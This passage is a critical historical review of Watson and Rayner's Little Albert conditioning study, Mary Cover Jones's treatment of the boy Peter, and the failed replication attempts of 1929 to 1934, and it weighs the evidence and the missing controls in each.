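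Harris finds little support for the idea that the noise worked as punishment. He counts at least four pairings in which the noise did not depend on anything Albert did, and several more in which the notes are unclear. The clear examples in the notes are two pairings with the rat and one with the dog, all at 11 months 20 days, after the strong reaction to the rat and the first test of transfer. Of the seven earlier pairings, two followed a touch, and the notes do not give the timing of the other five. The notes therefore do not rule out punishment during this earlier period, which matters most.

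Some of Albert's later behavior fits the idea that he had learned that touching brings a clang. When he first saw the rat in the lecture room, he showed no sudden fear but held his hands up and away from it. He did the same with the rabbit, though he plainly wanted to touch it. In the last session he pushed the coat away with his feet and never used his hands.

Punishment alone does not explain why Albert cried at the mere sight of the rat or crawled away from it when he could have avoided reaching for it. He probably learned both not to reach for the rat and to be upset by it. Watson and Rayner could have separated the two by striking the bar at a fixed moment after the rat appeared, whether or not he reached for it. If he had still cried at the rat, his reaching could not have been the cause.

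### Whether the fear spread

The evidence that Albert's fear spread comes mainly from one session, at 11 months 15 days, when he cried at the rabbit, the dog and the coat. By then Watson and Rayner had paired the noise only with the rat, most recently five days earlier. At 11 months 20 days they struck the bar again while showing him the rat, and tested the rabbit minutes later. They then struck the bar while showing him the rabbit, tested the dog, and struck the bar while showing him the dog. Any later fear of the rabbit or dog could therefore have come directly from its own pairing.

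The things Albert was shown at 11 months 15 days also differ in how much is known about his earlier reactions to them and in how they were used later.

| Thing shown | Named among the tests at nine months | Later frights connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Yes | One clang |
| Dog | Yes | One clang, then three barks in his face |
| Sealskin coat | No | None from the noise |
| Cotton wool | Yes | Not shown again |
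| Watson's hair | No | Not shown again |
| Observers' hair | No | Not shown again |
| Santa Claus mask | Masks with hair, yes | Adults forced his hand onto it three times |

The fur coat is the weakest evidence of a learned fear. Watson and Rayner ended their list of early tests with "etc.", so Albert may have seen the coat before, but nobody can check. A big dark fur suddenly put beside an infant might frighten him without any training. The mask is better evidence because he had reportedly played with it before.

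The strength of Albert's reactions is also odd, because learned reactions usually weaken as they spread from the original object to similar ones. On this day he whimpered at the rat and crawled away from it, but the notes don't mention tears. At the rabbit, which he had never met together with the noise, he burst into tears and crawled away. Something besides similarity to the rat was affecting how much he cried. Perhaps the rabbit was a bigger and more alarming animal, or perhaps two showings of the rat had already unsettled him.

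The order of the tests adds to the uncertainty. Watson and Rayner showed Albert the rat, then the rabbit, dog, coat, wool, hair and mask, and he reacted more mildly to the dog, coat and wool than to the rabbit. His reactions may have weakened because the objects were less like a rat, or just as easily because he was getting used to the procedure. Watson and Rayner could have distinguished these explanations by showing the wool first and the rabbit last on another day.

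Albert refused to touch Watson's hair, then immediately played with the hair of two observers. Bąbel and colleagues conclude that this rules out a fear of everything white or hairy. They are right that hair alone was not enough to frighten him. His play with the observers' hair also shows that he was not too upset by then to play with something other than his blocks.

Albert's refusal to touch Watson's hair but not the observers' hair does not show that he had learned to tell dangerous hair from safe hair. Harris points out that nobody knows how well Albert knew the observers, and guesses that one of them might have been his mother. Watson had also been present when the noise frightened Albert, so Albert may have been avoiding Watson himself rather than his hair. The psychologist Martin Seligman later assumed that Watson had probably not become frightening to Albert. Harris cites the refusal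 as evidence against this assumption, but a single refusal is also weak evidence that Albert feared Watson.

### The missing comparisons

Watson and Rayner could have learned much more with a few additions, most importantly an unpaired control. Zambetti and colleagues describe a change in learning theory that makes this comparison essential. Earlier theorists thought that two events only had to occur close together for an animal to connect them. Modern theorists hold that one event must help predict the other, so the noise must be more likely when the rat is present than when it is absent.

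In the first two sessions with pairings, the noise came in seven of the ten showings of the rat and never without it, so Albert could have learned to expect the noise when he saw the rat. But Watson and Rayner did not test an infant for whom the rat did not predict the noise, so they could not show that Albert cried because he had learned this.

A comparison child who saw the same animals at the same ages but heard no noise would have shown how much wariness comes with age. Watson and Rayner could have chosen one from the other infants living in the hospital. They were already giving these infants the same emotional tests, and several had never seen an animal before.

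Watson and Rayner also needed to test an unfamiliar object without fur. If Albert had cried at a strange rubber ball, his crying at the rabbit would have been little evidence of a fear learned from the rat. Harris notes that they tested no such object after the conditioning. The closest they came was the paper around the cotton wool, which Albert played with while avoiding the wool. This slightly supports their conclusion, but he may already have been familiar with paper, and it lay still, unlike the animals.

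Watson and Rayner had a good control object in the laboratory. When Albert was nine months old, they had shown him masks with and without hair. After the conditioning they showed him the bearded Santa Claus mask, but the notes record no further test with the hairless ones. A hairless mask of about the same size, also with a face, would have tested whether the hair made the difference. They could have learned more about the spread of his fear from that test, which would have taken about a minute, than from the whole session in the lecture room.

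Finally, Watson and Rayner knew what they hoped to see when they judged Albert's reactions, since Watson had published his prediction in advance. They chose terms such as "pronounced" and "slight" with the animal in full view. Blind scoring would have solved this, with an assistant rating film of Albert's face and movements without seeing the object or knowing whether it had been paired with the noise. Watson had a camera but used it to make a film for audiences.

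In an interview for Olson's *Why the Little Albert Experiment Could Never Happen Today*, Fridlund said that researchers did not refine many of the procedures for demonstrating Pavlovian fear conditioning until the 1980s. It is therefore unfair to hold Watson and Rayner to the strictest modern standards, but they needed no new method to show a second baby a rat or bring out a hairless mask. Fridlund also said that their conclusions "went well past their findings".

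### Harris's verdict and the best reply

In 1979 Harris concluded that it was time to class the data as "interesting but uninterpretable results". His reasons were the single subject, too few kinds of test object, subjective observation, inadequate follow-up and the mixture of Pavlovian conditioning with punishment. He thought Watson and Rayner must have noticed these flaws, and he pointed out that critics had seen them by 1929 and 1930. The psychologists who tried to repeat the experiment with other infants in those years mostly failed.

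Harris also argued that the technology for reliably measuring emotional reactions did not exist, but this excuses Watson too much. Watson had already recorded bodily reactions in earlier work, and Harris reports that Harold Jones had obtained lasting conditioned skin responses from an infant by 1930. A record of Albert's bodily reactions would still have needed a comparison infant to interpret, but it would have depended less on how Watson and Rayner interpreted his whimpers.

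Franz Samelson, a historian of psychology, followed in 1980 with *J. B. Watson's Little Albert, Cyril Burt's Twins, and the Need for a Critical Science*. Burt was a British psychologist whose twin studies had long served as evidence that intelligence is largely inherited, until critics found suspicious figures in them and accused him of fabrication. By discussing the cases together, Samelson turned attention to the psychologists who had accepted both. Albert's case is in one respect more embarrassing, because Watson and Rayner had reported its main weaknesses, the mixed reactions and the extra pairings, in their own article. Powell and colleagues cite Samelson and Harris on the study's weaknesses, and Beck and colleagues, who spent seven years looking for Albert, cite Samelson on its lack of rigor.

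The best reply to these critics is that Albert's behavior changed quickly and selectively. He went from hesitating at the rat to fleeing it within a single session, and five days later he still shrank from it but played happily with his blocks. No rival explanation easily accounts for all of this. Fear that comes with age would develop more slowly, no one was forcing contact when he first whimpered at the rat that day, and simple jumpiness should have worn off or appeared with other things too.

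Given this reply, Harris's "uninterpretable" is too harsh for the results with the rat, but it still fits those with the rabbit, dog and coat. The clanging very probably taught Albert to be wary of the rat, even if part of what he learned was that he shouldn't reach for it. The reply gives much weaker support to the claim that his fear spread. His reaction to the blocks shows that his distress had limits, but not that it depended on how much a thing resembled a rat, because the blocks were familiar toys and the experimenters used them to calm him.

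### What the film adds

Watson released a silent film of his infant research, *The Experimental Investigation of Babies*, in 1923. Many people find it more persuasive than the article because they can see Albert crying and turning away. Fridlund and colleagues worked from a digital copy of a 16-millimeter print that belonged to Harris. The copy runs 13 minutes 20 seconds, and Albert appears in four segments totaling about four minutes. Watson sits to Albert's right and presents the animals. Rayner is behind Albert or to his left, often with her hands on his back to hold him up or turn him toward the camera.

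Earlier critics had relied mainly on the published reports, but Powell and Schmaltz (2020) examined this footage in detail in *Did Little Albert actually acquire a conditioned fear of furry animals?* They concluded that the conditioning procedure was "largely ineffective" and that sensitization and growing older could readily account for the rather weak distress in the film.

According to Simply Psychology's summary of Powell and Schmaltz's analysis, the film shows Albert's early tests and his later reactions but none of the pairings with the noise. He was at first indifferent to the rat and tried to crawl over it. He cried only when it was put on his hand, which may just have startled him. His reactions to the rabbit, dog, coat and mask were mild and inconsistent, and Powell and Schmaltz thought surprise and an inborn wariness of things looming toward him could explain them. They judged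 his behavior to be within the normal range for an infant.

Powell and Schmaltz also asked why so many viewers see a conditioned fear. They suggested that viewers watch for fear, and find it in any whimper, because Watson states in the film's titles that conditioning has taken place. They also suggested that some viewers distrust behaviorism as cold and manipulative, and so readily believe that Watson could do this to a baby. If so, hostility to Watson has helped preserve his reputation for success. Someone could test these explanations by showing the clips without titles to people who have never heard of Albert and asking what they see.

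Powell and Schmaltz found signs that Watson had taken "literary license" in editing the film, including changing the order of the clips. They think he made it mainly to attract money for his research. This is a reason to trust the footage less as a record, but it also strengthens their argument, because Watson would presumably have chosen his most convincing scenes to impress donors, and even those show rather little fear.

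The editing makes it hard to tell when the later scenes took place. Beck dated the last two segments to 11 months, but Watson and Rayner wrote that they were filming at the end of the month's break, when Albert was over twelve months old. Fridlund and colleagues match a rabbit scene 10 minutes 47 seconds into the film to the notes for the last session, and a rat scene only 23 seconds later to the notes for 11 months 20 days. Both matches could be right if Watson spliced different days together, but a brief silent clip is also easy to match with the wrong trial. At another splice, two white pads under Albert disappear from one frame to the next, and nobody knows what happened between the two shots.

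Because the film is silent, viewers cannot hear whether Albert is crying or cooing, whether an adult is speaking to him, or whether someone has just struck the bar. According to the notes, he fretted in the last session with the rat on his arm but did not cry. At 11 months 20 days, the experimenters put the rat on his hand and struck the bar at the same moment, and he reacted violently. If the clip of him crying with the rat on his hand came from that day, the noise might have made him cry. Powell and Schmaltz identified no pairings in the film, but a silent clip alone cannot rule out that someone struck the bar behind his head.

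Experts have also drawn very different conclusions from the same four minutes of film. Fridlund and colleagues saw an unresponsive child who might be ill. Digdon, Powell and Harris (2014) disputed that reading in *Little Albert's alleged neurological impairment*. Powell and Schmaltz saw a fairly ordinary baby.

The film is most useful for judging how long Albert's fear lasted. If the later scenes come mainly from the final session, they show him a month after he last heard the clang, when he had already seen the rat without the noise a dozen times. In that case, his mild reactions are good evidence against the lasting fear that Watson claimed. They are much weaker evidence about whether he had learned to fear the rat at 11 months 10 days, because the film includes none of the seven pairings of rat and noise that came before the first test of transfer.

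## Mary Cover Jones and the boy Peter, 1924

Albert left the hospital before Watson and Rayner could try any of their four methods for removing a fear. Watson also wanted to know whether removing a child's fear of one animal would remove the fear of similar things. Mary Cover Jones, a psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, studied both questions with a small boy she called Peter.

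Jones had been a friend of Rosalie Rayner's at Vassar College, and she was married to Harold Jones, who later recorded conditioned skin responses in infants. Rutherford (2001) writes in *Introduction to "A Laboratory Study of Fear"* that a 1919 lecture by Watson about the Albert study settled her choice of psychology over pediatric medicine. That date is hard to reconcile with Beck and colleagues' estimate that the first pairing took place in February 1920, though Watson may have described his plans or his earlier tests on infants. By the time Jones met Peter, Watson had left academic life, but Teachers College had hired him as a consultant on the grant that paid for her work. He advised her and, as an editor, accepted her paper on Peter for publication.

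### What Peter feared

Peter was 2 years and 10 months old and lived in an institution that temporarily cared for children whose families could not keep them at home. Jones (1924), in *A Laboratory Study of Fear*, described him as healthy, active and of ordinary intelligence, with "a healthy passion for possessions". She wrote that he seemed "almost to be Albert grown a bit older". The important difference is that Peter's fears did not come from an experiment; he already had them when Jones found him.

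In the first session Peter was playing in a crib when the experimenter, hidden by a screen, let a white rat in from behind him. He screamed and fell flat on his back. The experimenter moved him to a chair and put a girl named Barbara in the crib, and she picked the rat up. Peter watched, complaining "my beads" whenever the rat touched a string of beads he had left behind. He would not play freely again for twenty-five minutes.

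The next day Jones showed Peter other objects. He cried at a fur rug, a fur coat and a hat with feathers, and he whimpered and drew back from cotton. But he picked up and held a white ball, and he showed no fear of a blue woolly sweater, a wooden doll or a white toy rabbit made of rough cloth.

Jones's list includes the kind of comparison object that Watson and Rayner mostly left out. The ball shows that whiteness alone did not frighten Peter, and the cloth rabbit shows that a rabbit's shape alone did not either. But the fur rug had a stuffed head, so Peter may have cried at the head and not the fur, and Jones does not say which of the objects Peter had seen before.

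Jones wrote that Peter's fear of the rat "extended" to the other things, but the tests cannot show that it started with the rat. He was more afraid of the rabbit than of the rat, so she chose the rabbit for the treatment.

### Playmates, a dog and a high chair

The treatment began on 4 December. Peter came to the laboratory each day to play with three other children, whom Jones had picked because they were not afraid of the rabbit. The rabbit was in the room for part of each play period. Now and then she brought Peter in alone to see how he was doing.

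To measure Peter's progress, Jones used her notes to list seventeen "degrees of toleration". At the lowest, a caged rabbit anywhere in the room frightened him. He then tolerated the cage twelve feet away, then four, then three, then close by, and after that the rabbit loose in the room. Later he touched it, held it on his lap and stayed alone in the room with it. At the highest degree, he let it nibble his fingers.

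Jones gave the seventeen steps in random order to six graduate students and instructors and asked them to arrange them by increasing tolerance. Their orderings correlated on average .70 with hers, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That supports the order of the steps, though some placements are debatable, such as ranking spitting at the rabbit and throwing things at it as more tolerant than touching it. The check did not test whether Jones scored Peter correctly on a given day, since the six judges did not watch him. She warned that the steps were not equal in size.

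By the seventh session Peter had gone from terror to walking up to the rabbit while two girls stroked it. "I touched him on the end," he said. Then he caught scarlet fever, and Jones could not work with him again until 7 March, more than eleven weeks after their last session. By then his fear had returned to its early level.

The nurse who fetched Peter from the hospital blamed a dog for the return of his fear. She said that as they were getting into a taxi, a large dog had run up and jumped at them, frightening them both, and Peter had lain in the taxi pale and quiet. Vervliet and Boddez read this as an early report of what psychologists now call reinstatement, in which a faded fear comes back after a new fright. (They say that his fear of rats returned, but the chart tracks his fear of the rabbit.) The dog is a plausible cause, but Peter's fear might have come back through the passage of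 time alone. Jones's companion paper describes another boy, Bobby, who had learned in three days to tolerate a rat. After nearly two months without seeing one, he cried and ran from it again, although no dog had jumped at him.

Jones now added food. She sat Peter in a high chair with something he liked to eat and brought the caged rabbit as close as she could without interfering with his eating. On 10 March he cried when the rabbit was four feet away and went back to his candy only when it was twenty feet away, still fussing, "I want you to put Bunny outside." Three minutes later he cried again. On 29 April he asked where the rabbit was, patted it and tried to lift it. It was too heavy, so he got the experimenter to help him move it to the window sill, where he played with it for several minutes.

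Rutherford calls this use of food the most successful procedure, and Vervliet and Boddez also think it worked best for Peter. Jones's account of her own chart makes that less certain. She singles out four sharp rises after the food began and links each one to other people. The first came when a boy named Lawrence climbed down from his high chair to look at the rabbit and Peter followed him. The next two came on a day when Peter was with a student assistant he adored and called his "papa". The fourth came after Peter refused the rabbit, then saw another child hold it and wanted it on his own lap. The food may have produced the slower gains in between, or kept him in the room long enough for the rest to work, but it is impossible to separate its effect from the other people's using the notes.

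Peter's case also cannot separate the effect of the food from extinction, because he repeatedly saw the rabbit without being harmed, apart from one slight scratch that set him back briefly. To isolate the effect of the food, Jones would have needed a second frightened child who saw the rabbit approach in the same way but had nothing to eat. Newall, Watson and colleagues (2017) ran a comparison of this kind with 73 children aged seven to twelve in *The relative effectiveness of extinction and counter-conditioning in diminishing children's fear*. They taught the children to fear a picture of an unfamiliar animal by pairing it with a scared face. Some children then saw the animal with a happy face, some saw it with no face, and some got no treatment. The happy face worked better, which supports Jones's belief that something pleasant helps more than repetition alone. Unlike Peter's fear, however,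 these fears were only a few minutes old.

Jones tried once to measure changes inside Peter's body, where Watson thought most of an emotion took place. Peter's diastolic blood pressure was 65 outside the laboratory and 80 inside it with the rabbit held close to him, so the laboratory itself may have contributed to the difference. A routine medical examination the next day made him suspicious of medical instruments, and Jones stopped taking the measurements.

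### The fears Jones did not treat

Jones had trained Peter only with the rabbit, so his reactions to everything else could answer Watson's question about whether the cure would spread.

| Object | Early tests | Last interview |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit (treated) | Near terror | Genuine fondness |
| White rat | Screamed and fell on his back | Much improved; would carry a tin box with rats or frogs inside |
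| Fur rug with stuffed head | Cried until it was gone | Much improved; fetched it when asked |
| Fur coat | Cried until it was gone | No fear |
| Cotton | Whimpered, withdrew, cried | No fear |
| Feathers | Cried | No fear |

At the same interview Jones showed Peter a mouse and a tangle of worms, neither of which had been used in the tests before. He moved away at first, but before the session ended he was carrying the worms around and watching the mouse with interest.

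Peter clearly improved, and more widely than one would expect if the benefit of the rabbit training had depended on resemblance to a rabbit. A rat is more like a rabbit than feathers or cotton are, yet he lost his fear of feathers and cotton entirely and his fear of the rat only in part. Perhaps the weaker fears were easier to lose, or Peter had become bolder in general. Jones also suggests the latter, writing that his tolerance of strange animals and unfamiliar situations had apparently increased. She does not report how often he met the other objects in the meantime, and he was also several months older and more at home in the laboratory.

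A modern experiment suggests how much those last factors can matter. In *Generalization of beneficial exposure effects to untreated stimuli from another fear category*, Kodzaga, Dere and Zlomuzica (2023) recruited 50 adults who feared both spiders and heights, and gave 24 of them a single session with a house spider. The session had fourteen steps, from watching the spider in a glass to letting it walk on a bare hand. The experimenter did each step first, much as Jones's fearless children had. All 50 adults climbed a church tower before and after, as far as they could bear, and the researchers scored each climb from 0 to 13. The treated group's score rose from 7.5 to 9.8, and that of the others, who had not yet been treated, rose from 7.6 to 8.8.

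Treating one fear did seem to help with an unrelated one, but only in how far people climbed and in a questionnaire about heights. The treated group's ratings of fear on the tower fell no more than the other group's. People who took the test twice without treatment also gained about half as much on the tower as the treated group. Peter's tests had no such comparison group, so part of his improvement with the coat and the cotton may also have come from repeated testing.

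Some of the wider evidence also counts against Jones's interpretation. According to *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, earlier research had found that learned fear spreads easily to things that look alike, but its extinction does not. If that holds for small children, the rabbit training by itself should not have cured Peter's fear of feathers. A general gain in confidence, which Kodzaga and colleagues offer as one explanation of their own result, would better explain why he lost that fear.

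### Seven methods compared

Peter was one of several children Jones treated. Her companion paper, *The Elimination of Children's Fears*, drew on a group of 70 children between three months and seven years old who lived in the institution, where she also lived and could watch them all day. To find frightened children, she exposed them to a standard series of situations, including a dark room, a snake, a rat, a frog, masks and loud sounds. Most of the children she tested showed no visible distress. Alpers (2024), in *Happy 100th anniversary, behavior therapy!*, credits her with comparing treatments in "not less than 70" children, but 70 is the size of the group in which she looked for frightened children. Jones names nine frightened children and gives no total for the number treated.

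Leaving a fear alone did not remove it. Rose, who was 21 months old, cried at a rabbit on 19 January and cried and trembled at it again on 5 February. Eleanor, the same age, pushed a frog away in January and ran from it in late March. These cases are the closest Jones came to an untreated comparison for Peter. They are weak evidence against the idea that he outgrew his fear, though none of them covered as long a period as his treatment.

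Talking about the feared animal did no better. For ten minutes a day, Jones told a four-year-old girl named Jean stories about rabbits and showed her *Peter Rabbit* and toy rabbits. Jean soon boasted, "I touched your rabbit, and stroked it, and it never cried." This was untrue, and when the real animal appeared at the end of the week, she ran about the room sobbing. Jones did not ridicule the children herself, but she saw them ridicule each other, which seemed to entrench a fear. Distraction helped temporarily. Arthur, who was four and afraid of frogs, ran to grab some crayons that Jones had put beside one, and afterwards reported with satisfaction that it hadn't bitten him.

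Jones was wary of showing children the feared thing repeatedly, a method she called "negative adaptation" and which Watson and Rayner had put first on their list of proposed treatments. She thought it more likely to increase the fear than reduce it, yet the only case she describes is a success. Godfried, aged three, cried at a rat, approached it cautiously the next time, and within days let it run up and touch him. Jones wanted children to like the animal, though, and Godfried had only stopped minding it. Alpers points out that the method resembles what therapists now call exposure, which became the most widely used treatment in the field.

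Jones reported "unqualified success" with only two methods, food and the example of other children. She also warned that food could backfire, since a careless experimenter might make the child afraid of the food instead. These may well have been the best methods she tried, but her paper cannot establish that, because she chose each child's method to suit the case and the time available, gave no count of successes and failures, and by her own account rarely used any method in pure form. Her evidence for food was Peter's case, in which she also used the example of other children.

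Rutherford reports that Columbia judged Jones's work with Peter too small for a doctoral dissertation, so she wrote hers on the development of 365 infants instead. The Peter study received little notice until the 1960s, when behavior therapists claimed Jones as a founder of their field. In 1974 she said that she would no longer be satisfied to treat a three-year-old's fears "without a later follow-up".

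### Where the fear came from

Jones could not say how Peter's fears began. She thought it unlikely that he had ever met a white rat, so his fear of it was probably not directly conditioned. She called all the fears she had treated "transferred" from some original fright that nobody had recorded, but this assumes Watson's account. Peter was tested better than Albert, and his reactions show that a child can fear a rat, a fur coat and a feathered hat while ignoring a ball and a cloth rabbit. Because no one saw any conditioning take place, his case cannot show that conditioning caused this pattern.

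Jones's description of Peter's home suggests another possible source of his fears, although she raises it only as a worry about his future. His mother cried in every interview and tried to control him with warnings such as "Come in Peter, some one wants to steal you." A boy who heard this daily might come to fear many things, even if no animal had ever hurt or startled him.

The companion paper does record one fear from its beginning. On 19 January a boy of 21 months named Vincent laughed at the rabbit and reached for it, even when the experimenter pushed it against his face. Later that day he was in the pen with a girl, apparently the same Rose, who cried when she saw the rabbit. He became afraid at once, though nobody had struck a steel bar behind him or dropped him. He stayed afraid for more than two weeks, until another child led him over to touch the rabbit. Jones thought that fears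 caught from other people were perhaps the most common kind of harmful fear.

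## The attempts to repeat the result, 1929 to 1934

Mary Cover Jones worked with fears that children already had. No second experimenter had yet used a loud noise to give an infant a new fear. Between 1929 and 1934, the psychologists Horace English, C. W. Valentine, Harold Jones, Hagman and Elsie Bregman each tried some version of this, and four of the five failed or nearly failed.

Later writers disagree about how to judge these attempts. Harris treats the failures as a serious problem for therapists who cite Albert as the model of a phobia. Ollendick and colleagues, in a chapter of Slater and Quinn (2012), *Developmental Psychology*, call the early results "rather mixed", because they count Harold Jones's attempt as a success. Reese thinks the failures show very little, since in most of them the noise did not frighten the children. He calls some of this work "quite amateurish", a phrase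 Watson had used of someone else's experiments.

### English's wooden duck

English, an American psychologist, showed one of his daughters a wooden duck and made a loud noise. He did this more than fifty times, but she never came to fear the duck. English acknowledged that she did not fear the noise either. The noise was therefore not an unconditioned stimulus for fear, and pairing it with the duck could not be expected to make her fear the duck.

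Reese criticizes English for continuing to use a noise that did not work. He contrasts this with what he calls bench research, in which the experimenter changes the procedure as results come in. Watson and Rayner worked this way, first checking that striking the steel bar made Albert cry, then adding pairings until he fled from the rat.

Reese is right that English should have looked for another noise long before the fiftieth trial. But an experimenter who is free to adjust the method, adding pairings until the child cries, will seldom have to report a failure. This does little harm if a comparison infant goes through the same changes without the pairing, but Watson and Rayner had no such infant.

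The duck was one of three cases in English's paper. English was also interested in fears that conditioning could not have produced, and thought a sense of "uncanniness" was an important part of them. Valentine agreed.

### Valentine's opera glasses and caterpillar

Valentine, a British psychologist, wanted to know which fears are inborn. He distrusted adults' accounts of their childhood fears, because few people remember their earliest frights accurately, and he preferred to watch small children. He had five of his own, and his later book, *The Psychology of Early Childhood* (1942), is based largely on almost daily observation of them over some twenty years.

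According to Harris, Valentine observed no conditioned fears from loud noises in his children. Reese replies that he could hardly have seen any. To see conditioning at home, a parent must be present when a neutral thing and a frightening event coincide, and must then notice how the child reacts to that thing. Valentine did not watch continuously, so he would have missed most such coincidences. But if a father who is also a psychologist cannot see these pairings in twenty years of family life, then Watson's claim that the home constantly produces them also lacks evidence.

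Valentine also ran two small experiments on one of his daughters, who was about a year old. In the first, he let her reach for a pair of opera glasses and blew a whistle behind her. The whistle did not upset her, and she did not become afraid of the glasses. In the second, he used a live caterpillar, and she screamed and turned away when she heard the whistle. Bąbel and colleagues count the caterpillar result as the only successful conditioning among the attempts by English, Valentine and Bregman, though the fear was weak and soon passed.

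The comparison used the same child and the same whistle with two different objects. Bąbel and colleagues suggest that it may confirm that small children are predisposed to fear particular kinds of things. But Reese points out that the girl already disliked the caterpillar before her father blew the whistle, so she may not have learned to associate the two. A child who is already uneasy is easier to startle, and a noise she would otherwise ignore may be enough to make her scream.

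Albert's case is stronger on this point than that of Valentine's daughter, because he showed no fear of the rat just before the first pairing, whereas she had been wary of the caterpillar from the start.

### Hagman's artificial thunder

Hagman's 1932 attempt is the least cited of the failures. His main study used questionnaires to find out what preschool children feared, and he added an experiment in which each child had a single pairing with artificial thunder. Only one of the 25 children showed any fear of the thunder, which Hagman conceded may have been ineffective.

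The noise was too weak for the experiment to show whether one pairing is enough to teach a fear. The results do give a rough idea of how hard it can be to frighten a group of children with a sound adults expect to be frightening.

### Bregman's fifteen infants

Bregman published the largest and most careful attempt on infants in 1934. Her background was in mental testing. According to the Jewish Women's Archive entry *Elsie Oschrin Bregman*, she worked at Macy's, the New York department store, from 1919 to 1921, earned a doctorate at Columbia based on research done at the store, and published *The Measurement of Intelligence* with Edward Thorndike in 1926. Watson had rejected Thorndike's inventory of inherited emotions. Thorndike described Bregman's infant experiment in his own book in 1935.

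Bregman wanted to find out whether conditioning could change an infant's attitude to an object in either direction. She used objects such as blocks of wood and pieces of curtain material. She paired some with a rattle or a ten-second melody, which she expected to be pleasant, and others with an electric cow-bell, which she expected to be unpleasant. Psychologists call this *differential conditioning*. The same subject meets two sets of stimuli with different consequences, and the experimenter then compares the subject's reactions to the two sets.

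None of the 15 infants learned to fear the objects paired with the bell, and their reactions to the two sets of objects did not differ in the way the procedure should have produced.

Unlike Watson and Rayner's design, Bregman's could distinguish conditioning from sensitization, which was an important improvement. If the bell had merely made an infant jumpy, the infant would have grown warier of all the objects, including those that came with the rattle. Reese regards the study as irrelevant to Watson and Rayner's because the procedure was different. That seems unfair to Bregman, since her procedure supplied a comparison that Watson and Rayner had left out.

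Reese's objection to the bell is much more serious. Thorndike wrote that the disagreeable events caused "fear or startle". Reese reports that the infants found the bell disagreeable but showed neither. The rattle and the melody were at most mildly agreeable. Harris refers his readers to Thorndike for Bregman's study, and a reader who relied on Thorndike's description would conclude that 15 frightened infants had failed to learn a fear. If Reese is right, the infants were only mildly annoyed, so their failure to learn a fear is much less surprising.

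The weakness of the bell does not fully explain Bregman's result. An infant who has heard an unpleasant bell several times with one object and a pleasant tune with another might be expected to prefer the second object a little, even without fearing the first, but Bregman did not find even that. Reese lists other features of the study that could have hidden a small preference. Bregman gave few training trials, spread them over several objects, and scored the infants' reactions with a very complicated system.

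The shortage of trials could matter a good deal. In *Classical Delay Eyeblink Conditioning in 4- and 5-Month-Old Human Infants*, a much later experiment, healthy infants heard a tone and felt a puff of air at the eye in two identical sessions a week apart. They showed no sign of learning in the first session, but over the two sessions they learned to blink at the tone, by comparison with infants who had received the tone and the puff unpaired. Learning in infants can therefore take more than one session to appear, and an experimenter who had stopped after the first would have reported a failure. The result does not show how many trials Bregman needed, because those infants were younger than Albert and a blink is different from a fear.

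### Harold Jones and the electric current

Harold Jones, Mary Cover Jones's husband, used a mild electric current instead of the loud noise as the unconditioned stimulus. His conditioned stimuli were a light and various sounds, and he measured the electrical response of the skin, which changes with slight sweating. In 1930 he reported that an infant had acquired a conditioned skin response and kept it over time.

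Jones's experiment is the best evidence from the period that an infant can learn to react to a harmless signal because of what has accompanied it. Jones changed the object, the unpleasant event and the measure, so the experiment does not repeat the Albert study. It also leaves open whether the infant was afraid. The skin response rises when a person is alert or surprised as well as frightened, and a baby could learn to expect the current without dreading it.

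Ollendick and colleagues count one success, based on another paper by Jones, from 1931, on the conditioning of outward emotional responses. Harris mentions only the skin responses and treats them separately from the attempts that used variations of Watson's method, all of which he counts as failures. The two conclusions are compatible because psychologists of the period had conditioned infants, but not with a noise and a toy.

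### How the studies differ from Albert's

| Study | Children | Object or signal | Unpleasant event and its effect | Pairings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Rayner, 1920 | Albert, 11 months | Live white rat | Hammer on steel bar; he jumped violently and later cried | 7 before the first test of transfer | Cried at the rat and crawled away |
| English, 1929 | One daughter | Wooden duck | Loud noise; no fear | More than 50 | No fear of the duck |
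| Valentine, 1930 | One daughter, about a year old | Opera glasses | Whistle; no fear | Several | No fear of the glasses |
| Valentine, 1930 | The same daughter | Live caterpillar, already disliked | Whistle; she screamed | Several | Weak, brief fear |
| Harold Jones, 1930 | An infant | Light and sounds | Mild electric current | Repeated | Lasting skin response |
| Hagman, 1932 | 25 preschool children | One pairing per child | Artificial thunder; 1 child afraid | 1 | No convincing test |
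| Bregman, 1934 | 15 infants | Wooden and cloth objects | Electric cow-bell; disliked, not feared | Few | No fear, and no difference from objects paired with pleasant events |

English, Valentine and Bregman all left out the rat, and none of them used a noise that frightened the children the way the steel bar frightened Albert. English made many pairings, but the noise caused no fright. Bregman made few pairings, with a noise that was somewhat unpleasant. A proper repetition needed a live, furry animal that the infant did not yet fear, a noise that reliably frightened that infant, and at least as many pairings as Albert had, and no one in these years combined all three.

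### Was the noise too weak?

This explanation fits well with English's case, Valentine's opera glasses and Hagman's thunder, and fairly well with Bregman's bell. It also fits Harold Jones's success, because he replaced the noise with something else. If it is correct, the failures are not evidence against conditioned fear, because the experimenters never produced the fear that was supposed to transfer to the object.

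This excuse weakens Watson's account of childhood fears, however. He held that a loud noise was one of the very few things that frighten infants from birth, and he and Rayner thought that new fears form in situations from a child's early home life. A whistle, a bell, imitation thunder and English's loud noise are closer to what a child hears at home than a hammer blow on a four-foot steel bar just behind the head. If sounds like those at home usually don't frighten children, the clang that frightened Albert was exceptional, and conditioning by noise can explain fewer of the fears that ordinary children have.

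Watson could have answered that the quality of a sound matters as much as its loudness, since he had said that pure tones were not very effective. But he would then have had to specify which sounds frighten infants before anyone tested them, because otherwise any failure could be blamed on the wrong kind of noise.

### Were the objects of the wrong kind?

Brender (1971), in *The Classical Conditioning of Positive and Negative Attitude Change*, suggests that people learn to fear some things more readily than others, since Watson and Rayner succeeded with a rat and Bregman failed with blocks and curtain material. Seligman, also in 1971, used the same contrast to support preparedness, the hypothesis that evolution made some fears easier to learn.

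The hypothesis may be true, but Bregman's study is poor evidence for it. She changed both the object and the noise, and she used no animal. To support the hypothesis, she would have had to pair the cow-bell with a rat as well and find that the infants came to fear the rat but not the blocks. Infants also tend to have met blocks and cloth many times without harm, which might have made them slower to learn to fear these objects, an effect called latent inhibition.

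Only Valentine paired the same noise with both an animal and an object, and the child already found his caterpillar unpleasant. Harold Jones's result also counts against a strong version of the idea of special readiness, since his infant learned to react to a light and to various sounds, none of which resembles a dangerous animal. Someone who believes in special readiness can reasonably reply that a skin response to a light is very different from a fear of it, and the experiments of the 1930s cannot settle whether that is right.

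### Was Albert unusual?

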